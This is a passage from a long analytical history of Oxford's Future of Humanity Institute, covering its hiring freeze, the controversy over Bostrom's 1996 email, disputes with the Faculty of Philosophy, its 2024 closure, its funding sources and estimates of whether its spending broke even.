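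By 2022 FHI was barely functioning as an organisation. The Faculty formally reviewed it early that year and has never published the result. FHI lost the ability to update its own website. When Tanya Singh left in June, the Faculty replaced her with an administrator who worked a fraction of her hours. One researcher, who received a job offer in late 2020 and started in October 2021, lost their line manager in mid-2022 and never got another. This researcher worked twenty feet from Bostrom's office for over a year but had contact with him only through one group call and an email thread or two. By January 2023 only a handful of researchers remained, though Sandberg and Toby Ord still ran a weekly seminar.

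For one summer it looked as if a new donor, FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, might change FHI's situation. He was planning to give enormous sums to work on the long-term future, and many people in FHI's building, including some of its staff, were travelling back and forth to his base in the Bahamas. FTX collapsed in November 2022. FHI could hardly have used his money during its fundraising freeze, but the scandal damaged the reputation of everyone associated with effective altruism. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that by then "it felt like FHI was dying a slow death".

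### The email of 1996

On 9 January 2023 Sandberg posted on Twitter an apology by Bostrom for an email from 1996. Bostrom had sent it, when he was 23, to the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group, during a discussion of offensive ways of speaking. He gave as an example the claim that Black people are more stupid than white people, and wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He added that he did not dislike Black people, but that most listeners would think the sentence expressed hatred, and he illustrated their reaction with a racial slur. He says he apologised to the list within 24 hours.

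Émile Torres had found the email. Torres is a former supporter, now a critic, of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Bostrom learned that Torres was likely to publish the email, so he released it himself. In the apology he completely repudiated it and called it disgusting. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair and sometimes led to differences in cognitive ability. He added that it was outside his area of expertise whether genes also contributed to differences between groups.

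That last remark caused much of the damage, because a reader could take it either as honest caution about a scientific question or as a refusal to give up the belief he was apologising for. Some people from FHI disapproved, and one alumnus called the apology "insensitive". The researcher without a line manager resigned that same month, partly because an association with FHI might harm a person's reputation.

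The university suspended Bostrom while it and the Faculty investigated. He could not contact his colleagues or do anything connected with FHI. His staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but, according to Ough, the university would discuss this only with the suspended director. In August 2023 a university representative told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He returned to work after up to seven months away.

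### The closure and Oxford's explanation

In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. Because these were fixed-term contracts, the Faculty could wind FHI down without dismissing anyone. Hammond apparently learned of the closure only in March 2024, when a university IT worker told him that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April.

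Bostrom was in the Alps, working on a new book. He told Ough that the end was a relief, because he had expected the Faculty to let FHI "bleed out". He then resigned from Oxford, according to The Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*. The remaining staff and some friends held a wake in a pub, where Ord said in a eulogy that FHI's death had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

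Oxford's first statement gave no reason for the closure. In a later statement to Ough, the university said "we regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that it had decided to close FHI "after such consideration". It again acknowledged FHI's contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. This describes a procedure but doesn't explain the decision. The university has never said why it stopped FHI from hiring and raising money, what the 2022 review found, or why the Global Priorities Institute could stay. Employers seldom discuss disputes with their own staff in public, so its silence isn't evidence of bad faith.

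Bostrom says the university told him privately that its reason was a lack of operational bandwidth to manage FHI. He asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision and was told it had not. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

When FHI had 40 staff, its own administrators did most of the work of managing it. Once they had gone, the Faculty had to do that work itself, so even a much smaller group could strain its bandwidth. The freeze had made it hard for FHI to replace its administrators, so the Faculty had helped to create the shortage that Oxford later gave as its reason for closing FHI.

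The Faculty also remained interested in the subject. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, which was to offer a community for "big-picture thinking" about AI. Ough suspects that Oxford designed it to replace FHI, with new staff and more respect for classical philosophy.

### Why the relationship failed

FHI attributed its closure to bureaucracy. Its closing statement cites "increasing administrative headwinds", and Sandberg writes of a "gradual suffocation". The best-known evidence is Carrick Flynn's 308 emails about one small grant, which FHI's staff jokingly turned into a unit of effort called "the Oxford". At five minutes per email, one Oxford would be about 26 hours of work. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, Flynn concludes that "FHI died because Oxford killed it" and insists that the number of emails is not exaggerated.

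The Faculty's rules also suited FHI badly. Sandberg recalls that it was nearly impossible to appoint a senior researcher from outside philosophy, although FHI existed to combine disciplines. He adds that the insistence on conventional academic careers practically prevented FHI from hiring some people from under-represented groups. Bostrom says the Faculty was used to hiring somebody to teach ancient philosophy and then waiting 40 years to hire a successor. He exaggerates, but a department that makes a few permanent appointments a year would have had trouble with an institute whose staff turned over every two or three years.

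Ó hÉigeartaigh disagrees about who was most to blame. He thinks the biggest single cause was probably Bostrom's "garden variety incompetence" in managing the relationship, borrowing a phrase that another commenter had offered as a possible description of Oxford. By his account, Bostrom was stubborn about a huge range of unimportant things, including fonts and expensive cups, and refused to follow procedures that would not have harmed the research. FHI treated many of these matters as battles to win, which took up a great deal of time on both sides and used up goodwill that FHI needed for the disputes that mattered. Ó hÉigeartaigh says Oxford's bureaucracy behaved very badly at times, but he considers it fairly normal for such an old and large institution. He adds that Bostrom knew what Oxford was like and benefited from its name.

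This is strong testimony, because Ó hÉigeartaigh admires Bostrom's intellectual independence and had little to gain by criticising him just after FHI closed. His success with the monthly meetings also suggests the problem could be fixed, at least in 2011. But he left before the worst years, and accepts that by then there may have been too much resentment on both sides for the same approach to work. Flynn, who also spent years dealing with the Faculty, divides the blame differently, but takes Ó hÉigeartaigh's view seriously and credits him with helping FHI survive.

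Other insiders support parts of the criticism. Cotton-Barratt's letter described the same neglect of the university. Carla Zoe Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom's "autocratic leadership" overrode signs that something was wrong. She thinks stubbornness is good in a philosopher but bad in someone running an institute in a political setting. Even in his official history, Sandberg admits that FHI made "serious missteps" in its messages to other parts of the university, because it misjudged how people there would understand them.

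A third explanation is that the two sides valued different things. Niel Bowerman's contrast between well-cited papers and ideas that might improve the world helps explain why FHI's success did not protect it. A bestseller, a speech to a UN committee and a large foundation grant impressed FHI's supporters more than they impressed philosophers. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute. FHI's money was also of limited use to the faculty, because donors had given it for FHI's research and not for teaching philosophy.

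Sandberg also links the conflict to FHI's growth in a personal essay quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. He compares Oxford to a coral reef where fish hide in small holes, and FHI to a fish that outgrew its hole and had to either live exposed or enlarge the hole and upset its neighbours. A commenter in the same discussion had heard that the main problem was hiring many junior people for the governance team and the scholars programme. Another replied that this was only a small part of the explanation.

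The Global Priorities Institute, the most useful comparison, belonged to the same Faculty, moved into the same building, took money from some of the same donors and also had close ties to effective altruism, yet it outlasted FHI. This makes it hard to believe that Oxford's bureaucracy alone caused FHI's closure, or that, as a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism suspected, the Faculty was simply hostile to effective altruism. But the comparison can't show whether FHI's problem was its management or its kind of research, because the Global Priorities Institute also did work that other academics found easier to recognise.

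Reputational damage could not have started the conflict, because the freeze began about two years before FTX collapsed and Bostrom's email became public. Both events could still have contributed to the closure, since they gave a Faculty already tired of FHI even less reason to rescue it in 2023. Oxford's denial is some evidence that the email played no part, but the university had just cleared Bostrom and could not easily have given the email as its reason.

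FHI's neglect of the Faculty is probably the main reason the relationship broke down, and rapid growth made that neglect much more damaging. But it does much less to explain the Faculty's response, a freeze of more than three years that mainly hurt researchers and administrators who had no control over how Bostrom treated the university. Donors were paying partly for Bostrom's refusal to behave like an ordinary academic, and that refusal also contributed to the conflict.

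### Lost research and exhausted staff

One of the clearest losses came before the freeze. During the first wave of Covid-19, Jan Kulveit led FHI's forecasting project and wanted to extend it to medium-range global forecasts that could warn of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire software engineers from outside. The expansion never happened. Kulveit told Ough that universities process grants too slowly for a crisis, and he came to worry that they would also be too slow for other risks FHI studied.

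Some of FHI's staff believe the delay led to deaths. They may be right, but governments had plenty of other warnings. Britain's own scientific advisers recommended a brief lockdown in September 2020, but the government waited until November to impose one on England. A better forecast from Oxford would have saved lives only where officials were willing to act on it, perhaps in countries with fewer modellers of their own. The episode is better evidence of slowness than of hostility, because nobody has suggested that the Faculty wanted to stop this project in particular.

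The freeze prevented FHI from hiring a new generation of researchers. The scholars programme took about ten people a year for two years each, so by missing the 2021, 2022 and 2023 rounds FHI lost about 30 scholars, or 60 years of work. Ough also heard that FHI lost a recruit because the Faculty moved too slowly. Many of these people will have found similar work elsewhere, especially as jobs in AI safety multiplied. But FHI's own projects could not continue elsewhere, and the regular biosecurity seminar, for example, stopped when the researcher who ran it went part-time.

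The administrators gave up much of their own time. Bostrom recalls in Sandberg's report that Singh worked "literal 21 or 22 hour workdays" for weeks, and that Andrew Snyder-Beattie spent weekends clearing his inbox. Flynn, who was there, confirms the hours. A 21-hour day is nearly three ordinary working days, so FHI was getting almost three administrators' hours from one person on a modest university salary.

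Bostrom calls these efforts heroic. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, Flynn is grateful for them but does not want anyone to imitate them. He writes that his colleagues' sacrifices later had terrible consequences for their physical and mental health, their families and sometimes their careers. Ó hÉigeartaigh says he left partly because of the habit of praising people for overwork instead of fixing what made it necessary. He believes FHI could have fixed the problem while he was there.

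Donors would not have seen in any budget that FHI depended on one person working 21 hours a day. Her overwork made the institute look cheaper to run than it was, and hid how fragile it had become, because it would be in serious trouble as soon as she left.

### Critics in the press and the replies

The closure prompted newspapers to revisit the email and the scandals around effective altruism. The Guardian called it a further blow to movements that had become "mired in scandals" involving racism, sexual harassment and financial fraud, and named Musk in its headline. Ough objects that the paper played up a single donation by Musk. His complaint about the headline is reasonable, since Musk supplied only a small part of FHI's money and never ran it. The Guardian's account of Bostrom's email was accurate.

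Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, used a harsher phrase in its headline, *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*. Eugenics is the attempt to improve the human population by influencing who has children or which children are born. In the 20th century, governments used it to justify forcible sterilisation and, in Nazi Germany, mass murder. Torres and other critics took Bostrom's email and apology as evidence that a hateful form of eugenics lay behind longtermism.

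The critics have evidence beyond one email. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom considered whether less intelligent people might have more children and so gradually lower humanity's abilities. He thought this unlikely to matter, because genetic engineering would develop much faster, but the passage shows that he knew of an old eugenic fear and took it seriously enough to answer. FHI spent its early years on human enhancement, and *Superintelligence* estimates how many IQ points parents could gain by choosing among embryos.

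In his apology Bostrom denied supporting eugenics as people commonly understand the word. He pointed out that bioethicists sometimes use it much more broadly, to include letting parents who use IVF screen their embryos, which is legal in many countries. There is a large moral difference between a state sterilising people and a couple choosing an embryo. Critics can reply that millions of private choices may spread the same contempt for people with disabilities or low test scores. That objection applies to enhancement in general, and many philosophers outside FHI disagree about it.

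The charge doesn't fit FHI's later work well. By the time it closed, FHI had worked mainly on AI, pandemics and other catastrophic risks for more than a decade, and preventing a pandemic doesn't depend on believing in inherited differences between groups. Cherwell itself, citing Bostrom and Sandberg, attributes the closure to bureaucracy and a "pressure to conform". The university's August 2023 finding is also a partial answer, but it concerned Bostrom's own beliefs and the sincerity of his apology, not longtermism or FHI's research.

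Cremer objected to the research itself, telling Ough that much of it was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to people's understanding of global risk. FHI tended to divide risks into separate subjects such as AI and engineered viruses, whereas she wants to study the institutions and incentives that produce many dangers at once. Ough illustrates this with factory farming, which makes new animal diseases more likely while the profits go to a few companies. People worried about existential risk have put their effort into better protective equipment, which would help only after a disease had begun to spread.

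FHI usually answered that such root causes are real but that a small institute is unlikely to change them quickly. Seth Baum, who runs another think tank on catastrophic risk, also defends FHI's standards. He thinks Bostrom's prediction of a single, highly independent AI now looks dated, but that FHI backed up its fame with significant research. He contrasts it with celebrities such as Stephen Hawking and Steven Pinker, who wrote about humanity's future without becoming experts in it.

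## Whether the money would have gone further outside Oxford

Oxford's rules wasted a lot of FHI's time and did the most damage in its later years, but the university also gave FHI advantages that donors could not easily have bought elsewhere. Oxford's name was most valuable in the early years, when hardly anyone took FHI's subjects seriously.

### What the Oxford name was worth

The Singularity Institute's record suggests how much similar work could achieve outside a university. Its budget was like FHI's, but it had attracted almost no academic citations by 2011. Karnofsky made AI a priority only after seeing how people received *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom wrote as an Oxford professor and published with Oxford University Press. Bostrom accounts for part of the difference, since he was already publishing in academic journals before FHI existed. But he would have found it harder to get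 a hearing for machine superintelligence at an institute in California with no university behind it.

Politicians and officials also had less reason to fear looking foolish when their adviser came from Oxford. Allan Dafoe, for example, addressed the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. Sandberg recalls delegations of civil servants who came to learn how to set up good research institutes in their own countries. The university also helped with recruitment because it could award doctorates. FHI's doctoral students studied subjects as varied as law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology, a mixture few non-profits could have attracted.

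Ough notes that new staff had to fit into Oxford's pay scale however rich FHI became. That must have put some people off, but it also kept researchers cheap for donors. Amlin paid £75,000 per person-year from 2013, or roughly $120,000. GovAI, which sets its own salaries, spent about $200,000 in 2024 for each full-time employee it had at the end of the year, though that includes the cost of its fellowships and a decade of inflation. An independent FHI would probably have hired better or faster, and paid more for each person.

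### Who lent prestige to whom

In a forum discussion of Sandberg's report, one reader asked why FHI had needed to manage its relationship with Oxford at all, since it brought the university prestige and money. A commenter called Rebecca couldn't see why anyone thought FHI gave Oxford prestige rather than the other way round. Linch replied that people will forget most academic philosophy but perhaps not FHI's, and that influence roughly becomes prestige with age, as new money becomes old money. Rebecca disagreed, saying that a polarising thinker can have many powerful admirers who would rather not mention him in public. Another commenter said an ordinary philosophy department would consider FHI's list of celebrated papers short for nearly two decades of work.

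Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested in the same discussion that FHI had gained prestige from Oxford and would bring Oxford more in return over time, without losing any of its own.

Cotton-Barratt's account fits the dates well. In 2005 FHI had only Bostrom's ideas and Oxford's name, and ten years later it had a bestseller, *Superintelligence*. But most of the benefit Oxford got in return went to the university as a whole, while the Faculty did the paperwork. If he is right, FHI could have left Oxford once the book had made it famous and kept much of its reputation.

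### What the rules cost

The Faculty controlled FHI's appointments and accounts, so it could delay almost anything, including the grant for pandemic forecasts. FHI also offered short contracts, and a philosopher in the forum discussion pointed out that mid-career academics, especially those with families, will seldom give up a permanent post for a temporary one. They could have supervised FHI's junior researchers, and lack of supervision was one of Open Philanthropy's reservations in 2017. Another commenter thought that future institutes should start outside universities and offer their staff reasonable job security.

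Some of the rules were merely silly. From 2021, FHI shared an office building, Trajan House, with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities. University employees could not use the building's nap room, although the charities' staff could.

### Charities that worked around the university

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a Californian charity founded in 2017, tried to help university researchers work as quickly as a small company. In its first proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI (2017) asked for $403,890, mostly to hire contractors for an AI safety group at Berkeley, and named FHI as another group it expected to support. When the Berkeley group held a workshop outside office hours and no university staff were free, BERI hired somebody to run it. BERI's web developer usually made changes to the group's website the same day someone requested them.

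BERI has continued this approach and has since provided over $6 million of support at Oxford, Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere, according to *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*. Open Philanthropy later gave it $35,000 to support the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, so Oxford researchers were still using BERI for a new institute. But BERI mainly helped with things like equipment, software, food and contract work. It could not give anyone a post at Oxford, which is what FHI needed from 2020.

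FHI's leaders had a more ambitious idea, which was to set up their own charity, the Future of Humanity Foundation, to fund British research on existential risk and support FHI. *Seeking a CEO for new x-risk funding charity in the UK* advertised for a chief executive who would register the Foundation as a charity and as a visa sponsor. British employers need a sponsor licence to hire most foreign workers. With one, the Foundation could in principle have employed researchers from anywhere without asking the Faculty.

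The Foundation became a charity on 23 November 2020, around the time the hiring freeze began. OpenCharities' *Future Of Humanity Foundation* lists its trustees: Bostrom as chair, Tanya Singh, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nick Beckstead. Beckstead was still at Open Philanthropy, so someone at FHI's main funder was also a trustee of the charity supporting it.

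In the year to March 2022 the Foundation had an income of £270,351 and spent £72,821, slightly less than Amlin had paid for one researcher for a year, according to the Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation*. The Foundation then stopped filing accounts. The regulator's *Trustees Future of Humanity Foundation* still listed the same five trustees when the accounts were 695 days overdue. The researcher who had lost their line manager heard nothing about the Foundation while working at FHI.

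It is unclear why the Foundation stayed so small. Bostrom and Singh were already overstretched at FHI, and the freeze gave them more urgent problems. Employing FHI's researchers would also have effectively made the Foundation a new institute, and FHI's senior staff were reluctant to leave Oxford.

### The rescue plans

The mildest plan that FHI's senior staff discussed in its last years was for Bostrom to direct the research while a chief executive ran the institute. This would have dealt with most of Cotton-Barratt's complaints about Bostrom's management. But a chief executive inside the university would still have needed the Faculty's agreement to hire anyone, and during the freeze even appointing the chief executive would presumably have required an exception.

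Joining one of Oxford's colleges might have removed that obstacle, because colleges govern themselves and employ their own staff. FHI would have left the Faculty but stayed at Oxford. Ough reports that the move never happened but gives no specific reason. A college might reasonably have hesitated to take on an institute with temporary funding and a bad relationship with the Faculty.

FHI also talked with the physicists about moving to their department. This made some sense, since physics departments are used to large grants and to researchers on short contracts. FHI's staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged the transfer. Ough doesn't report any evidence for that, and the physicists may have had their own doubts about a group that worked mostly on AI, pandemics and ethics.

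Leaving the university needed much less cooperation from Oxford than any of these plans, as GovAI had shown in 2021. The idea failed mainly because staff valued their association with Oxford. This made sense for junior researchers, since an Oxford post would help them get their next job, but less sense for Bostrom and Ord, whose books had already made them well known.

FHI had some time to act. Before Bostrom's email became public in January 2023, someone who later commented on *FHI has shut down yesterday* was consulted for a review of FHI's position within Oxford and its options. The university then suspended FHI's director, who would have had to negotiate any move.

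### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute was a test of whether the same Faculty could house a similar institute that behaved more conventionally. It worked in philosophy, economics and psychology, and tried to interest other academics in its questions. A philosophy department can recognise what it did as success. It held 20 workshops, ran two series of public lectures named after famous scholars and, by its own list, placed 14 people from its economics training programme at universities such as Stanford, MIT and Chicago.

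The Global Priorities Institute's choice of director was also conventional. Vivalt, an economist, thanked the University of Toronto in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* for giving her leave to take the job. Such an arrangement fits academic custom, whereas Oxford refused when Dafoe wanted to combine his post there with one at DeepMind.

Sandberg has written that if FHI had an intellectual failing, it was probably a shared picture of the world that needed more constant challenge. The Global Priorities Institute's more academic style also produced some of that challenge. In a 2024 working paper there, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues against the anthropic shadow, a bias that FHI's researchers had named in 2010.

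Good relations with the Faculty allowed the Global Priorities Institute to keep hiring when FHI couldn't, and to close without a public quarrel, but they did not secure it a permanent place at Oxford. It closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after FHI, and has given no reason. It may have lost its funding or its leading staff, or the Faculty may have wanted it gone. Donors would draw a different lesson from each explanation.

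### What came after FHI

Bostrom now directs research at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he founded, according to *Media resources and contact information*. It became a registered company in August 2023, the month the university cleared him and eight months before FHI closed, so somebody was already preparing to work outside Oxford. Its first director, Toby Newberry, had worked at FHI and the Global Priorities Institute. Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, and was finishing *Grand Futures*, an enormous book on the physical limits of what civilisations can achieve. Ord stayed in Oxford to work on AI governance at the Martin School, which had provided FHI's first funding.

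Ord's move shows that there was an alternative to the Faculty within Oxford. The Martin School supports research that crosses departments, so it would have been a natural place for FHI to go, although it may not have wanted a group of 40.

These successors continue much of FHI's research but divide it between them. This division hardly matters for AI safety and governance. According to FHI's closing statement, AI companies, government agencies and specialised research centres now work on topics that once had a marginal place in one philosophy department. Bostrom has written that FHI had "basically served out its purpose". Sandberg sees an advantage in having several organisations, since they can criticise one another and one failure will not destroy the field. A friend of his suggested closing every organisation after 20 years and rebuilding only those that are still useful.

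The loss is greater for subjects with no obvious customer. An AI company will pay for research on whether its model lies, but not for research on why we see no sign of alien life. FHI also brought philosophers, biologists and programmers together, and several of its better papers came from these collaborations. One former member told Sandberg that copying FHI's structure without its rare people and culture would be like a cargo cult, in which islanders built imitation airstrips and waited for planes to land. Ord said at FHI's wake that perhaps nothing would replace that particular kind of organisation, and that perhaps this was all right.

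### Leaving in 2019 or 2020

Bostrom wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, which could mean closing FHI or, more interestingly, moving it. Closing it then would have lost the pandemic research and probably some of the policy work that followed *The Precipice*.

Suppose FHI had 30 staff at the start of 2021, not counting the governance team, and shrank steadily to five by its closure about three and a quarter years later. That is about 57 person-years of work over that period. An independent institute could have kept replacing people who left, but it would have lost some staff by moving, and the work of those who remained might have been worth less without Oxford's name.

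| If FHI had moved before 2021 | Person-years by April 2024 | Moving does more good if losing the name cuts the value of the work by less than |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps all 30 staff | 98 | 42% |
| It keeps 24 | 78 | 27% |
| It keeps 24 but loses six months to the move | 66 | 14% |
| It keeps 18 | 59 | 3% |

These staff numbers are invented, but the middle rows seem realistic. By 2020 FHI was so well known that losing Oxford's name would probably have reduced its value by less than a quarter. GovAI raised money quickly after it left Oxford, so donors did not insist on a university. The table also leaves out any work an independent FHI would have done after April 2024.

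Leaving Oxford would probably have increased the total good FHI did by more than it increased the good done per pound. An independent FHI would have spent money that in fact went unspent, and Open Philanthropy already expected extra spending at FHI to achieve less and less. Salaries would also have risen. Most of the gain per pound would have come from time saved on administration.

Leaving Oxford would not have changed FHI's director, and an independent institute has to handle its own payroll, leases and visas, so FHI would have needed a strong chief executive from the first day. The Future of Humanity Foundation had no Faculty above it and still achieved very little, which is weak evidence that an independent FHI might have struggled too.

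Moving outside Oxford would also have been cheaper a year or two before late 2019, by which time Open Philanthropy had already committed most of its largest grant through the university. In early 2018, Open Philanthropy could have offered the same sum to an outside institute, with Oxford fellowships for anyone who wanted to keep the connection. Nobody could have foreseen the freeze then, but Open Philanthropy could have asked FHI's administrators how long hiring took.

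## What it cost in total and what would count as breaking even

Donors are on record as committing about £23 million to FHI, and the true total is probably somewhat higher. The table combines Sandberg's totals with the funders' own figures. The pound values are approximate and use exchange rates of the time.

| Source | Period | Amount | In £m | Gaps and overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first round | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | 1.3 | |
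| EU, human enhancement project | 2006–2008 | Unknown | – | FHI shared Oxford's part with another centre |
| Oxford Martin School, future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | 1.2 | |
| Private supplement to that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 | 0 or 0.2 | May be part of the next row |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 | 0.8 | |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | 0.9 | |
| Future of Life Institute | From 2015 | $1.8m | 1.2 | Probably includes money shared with Cambridge |
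| European Research Council | Later 2010s | €2m | 1.6 | |
| Alexander Tamas, Leverhulme Trust | 2010s | Unknown | – | |
| Open Philanthropy, eight grants | 2016–2021 | $20.4m | 15.8 | FHI did not spend it all |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | By July 2022 | Nearly $250,000 | 0.2 | |
| Small gifts from the public | Various | Unknown | – | |
| Known total | | | About 23 | |

Sandberg describes the £225,000 as one donor's addition to the Martin School's programme, and separately gives a total for private individuals. Funding up to 2016 comes to £4.2 million if that total includes the £225,000, and £4.4 million if it does not. His percentages for those years are too rounded to show which is right. They also add up to 100% without the EU project or the 2015 safety grants, so FHI's real income in that period was higher than either figure.

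The other overlaps are tiny. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017) describes the first grant as part of the larger one that followed, so the table may count £88,922 twice. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI* records about $17,000 that reached FHI's governance team through BERI, the Californian charity, and that may be missing from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total. The table also leaves out the grants for shared offices and the income of the Future of Humanity Foundation. Counting all of that money as FHI's would add about £2.4 million, but this would overstate FHI's share because several charities used the offices.

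FHI spent less than donors committed. If £5.5 million of the 2018 package and all of the 2021 grant for early-career researchers went unspent, which is close to the worst case, FHI spent about £15 million of the known funding. If it used everything, it spent £23 million.

### Early money and late money

When *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, FHI had received at most £4.4 million of the recorded money, less than a fifth of the eventual total. By then it had also produced the papers on information hazards, anthropic shadow and the unilateralist's curse. A donor who divides everything FHI achieved by everything it received will therefore overstate what the later grants achieved per pound.

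If half of all the good FHI did came from the money it received before about 2015, each pound of the later £18.6 million did about a quarter as much good as each earlier pound. If FHI spent only £15 million in total, the later spending was about £11 million, and the ratio rises to 40%. The later money would have to account for about four-fifths of FHI's value for the two periods to have done equally well per pound committed.

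Even that ratio is an average for the money after 2014. The last pounds probably achieved less, because the hiring freeze stopped FHI from using them well.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the later donors. They could not have funded *Superintelligence*, which was already published, and their grants have had less time to show results. The early returns also look better in hindsight than they could have in advance. Few small institutes produce an international bestseller, and a funder who set up ten more on £4.4 million each should not expect ten such books.

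### The later grants' claim to GovAI and the alumni

A defender of the later grants would be partly right to answer that they paid for GovAI and a generation of researchers, who may eventually matter more than the book. The 2018 package supported both the governance programme and the research scholars, and Open Philanthropy says its earlier grants had already helped to fund the governance programme.

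The governance programme was cheap, however. It had five to nine core researchers at Oxford. At the £75,000 per person-year that Amlin paid, three years of a team that size would have cost £1.1 million to £2 million, or at most 13% of what Open Philanthropy committed. The programme's reports on malicious uses of AI and on China came out a few months before the 2018 package. If GovAI turns out to be one of the great successes that hits-based funders look for, it could justify all of the later money. But its success would be a better argument for funding Allan Dafoe's team than for giving FHI £13 million.

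Alumni careers provide less evidence than one might expect that the later money was well spent. Of the 12 prominent alumni outside GovAI covered in this history, only Ozzie Gooen, Robert Long and Cassidy Nelson clearly joined after July 2018. Piers Millett came with the small biosecurity grant of 2016, which may have been the best value of any grant Open Philanthropy gave FHI. Most of the others had arrived, and several had left, before the large grants began. Younger alumni may still become as prominent.

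At Amlin's rate, a research scholar's two years cost £150,000. If one scholar in ten came to lead a research team only because of those two years, each extra leader cost £1.5 million. That could be excellent value if the leader starts a new field, but poor value if a rejected applicant would have done the same work nearly as well.

### What an outside donor concluded at the time

Few outsiders tried to compare FHI with its rivals. One private donor did, posting long yearly reviews of AI safety organisations on an effective altruism forum and judging each mainly by its recent papers and budget.

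The first review, in December 2016, was favourable. FHI had spent £1.1 million that year, about $1.4 million, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had spent $1.75 million. Of the five papers the reviewer valued most, FHI had contributed to one, on safely interruptible agents, and MIRI had contributed to three. The reviewer thought FHI's work was more likely to be useful but MIRI's was less likely to get done anywhere else, and decided to give to both, with somewhat more going to MIRI. The reviewer was also encouraged that the best work at each institute came from people other than its founder, which suggested that both institutes could grow. Three months later, Open Philanthropy was more worried about how much of FHI's best work came from its founder, Bostrom.

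FHI asked the reviewer to leave it out in 2017. The reviewer did so, but wrote that FHI would otherwise have been a strong candidate for a donation, depending on its finances.

By December 2018, five months after Open Philanthropy's largest award, the advice had changed. The reviewer still rated FHI's research very highly but gave to an AI safety centre at Berkeley and to Seth Baum's small think tank instead. FHI had not answered questions about donations, and it seemed to lack talent more than money. It also needed the money for a researcher's whole contract before it could hire, which made each post more expensive to support. At Amlin's rate, a three-year post would have required £225,000 in advance.

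The December 2020 review grouped FHI with DeepMind and OpenAI as places that were doing more and more of the best work but were unlikely to benefit from extra donations. FHI then wrote that it could not share financial information but would still appreciate gifts. A year later the reviewer reported that the university had banned FHI from raising funds, and complained that nobody would explain why, which made it very hard for donors to check what their gifts would support.

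This was one volunteer's opinion, and it covered only AI. The reviewer had interned at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had applied for a job at FHI, and in 2021 declared conflicts of interest without being able to name them all. But the reviews show that by the end of 2018 an outsider with public information could tell average return from marginal return. The reviewer still thought highly of FHI's research even as the case for giving FHI more money got weaker. Four months after the 2020 review, Open Philanthropy awarded FHI another $3.1 million.

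### How small a benefit would repay £20 million

Suppose FHI spent £20 million, which is within the likely range. Suppose also that the donors could instead have prevented deaths for £4,000 each, which is roughly what the best global health charities achieve. The money would then have saved 5,000 lives. About eight billion people are alive, so FHI breaks even if

reduction in the risk of everyone dying = 5,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000

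which is about one in 1.6 million. Doubling the cost to allow for the income that staff gave up and the hours they spent on disputes with the Faculty would raise this only to one in 800,000.

The answer depends far more on what the donors count and what else they would have done with the money.

| What the donor counts | Best alternative use of £20m | Reduction FHI must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Preventing deaths at £4,000 each | 1 in 1.6 million |
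| Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> possible future lives | Preventing deaths at £4,000 each | 1 in 2 trillion |
| Existential risk only | Other work that cuts it by 1 in a million per £1m | 1 in 50,000 |

The last row is the fairest test for Open Philanthropy's grants, because that money would probably have gone to other work on the same dangers. It is about 30 times as demanding as the first row, even though it describes a donor who cares more about existential risk.

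Each donor also has to count only the benefits its own money bought. By the test in the first row, Open Philanthropy's £15.8 million broke even if FHI's work after 2016 reduced the risk by about one in two million. The effect of *Superintelligence*, good or bad, counts only for the earlier donors.

### How a chance of harm changes the answer

Suppose there is a 30% chance that FHI reduced the risk of everyone dying by one in 100,000, which is worth 80,000 lives. The expected benefit is then 24,000 lives, nearly five times the 5,000 needed to break even. But FHI may instead have made things worse, for example by helping to start a race between AI companies or by drawing attention to a dangerous technology. The next table shows the expected number of lives saved after subtracting that harm.

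| Chance that FHI did harm | Harm as large as the benefit | Twice as large | Five times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 16,000 | 8,000 | −16,000 |
| 20% | 8,000 | −8,000 | −56,000 |
| 30% | 0 | −24,000 | −96,000 |

FHI fails to break even in seven of the 12 cases. If the harm would be five times as large as the benefit, a 5% chance of harm is enough to keep FHI from breaking even. Cutting the cost from £20 million to £10 million changes only one result, the 4,000 in the top row.

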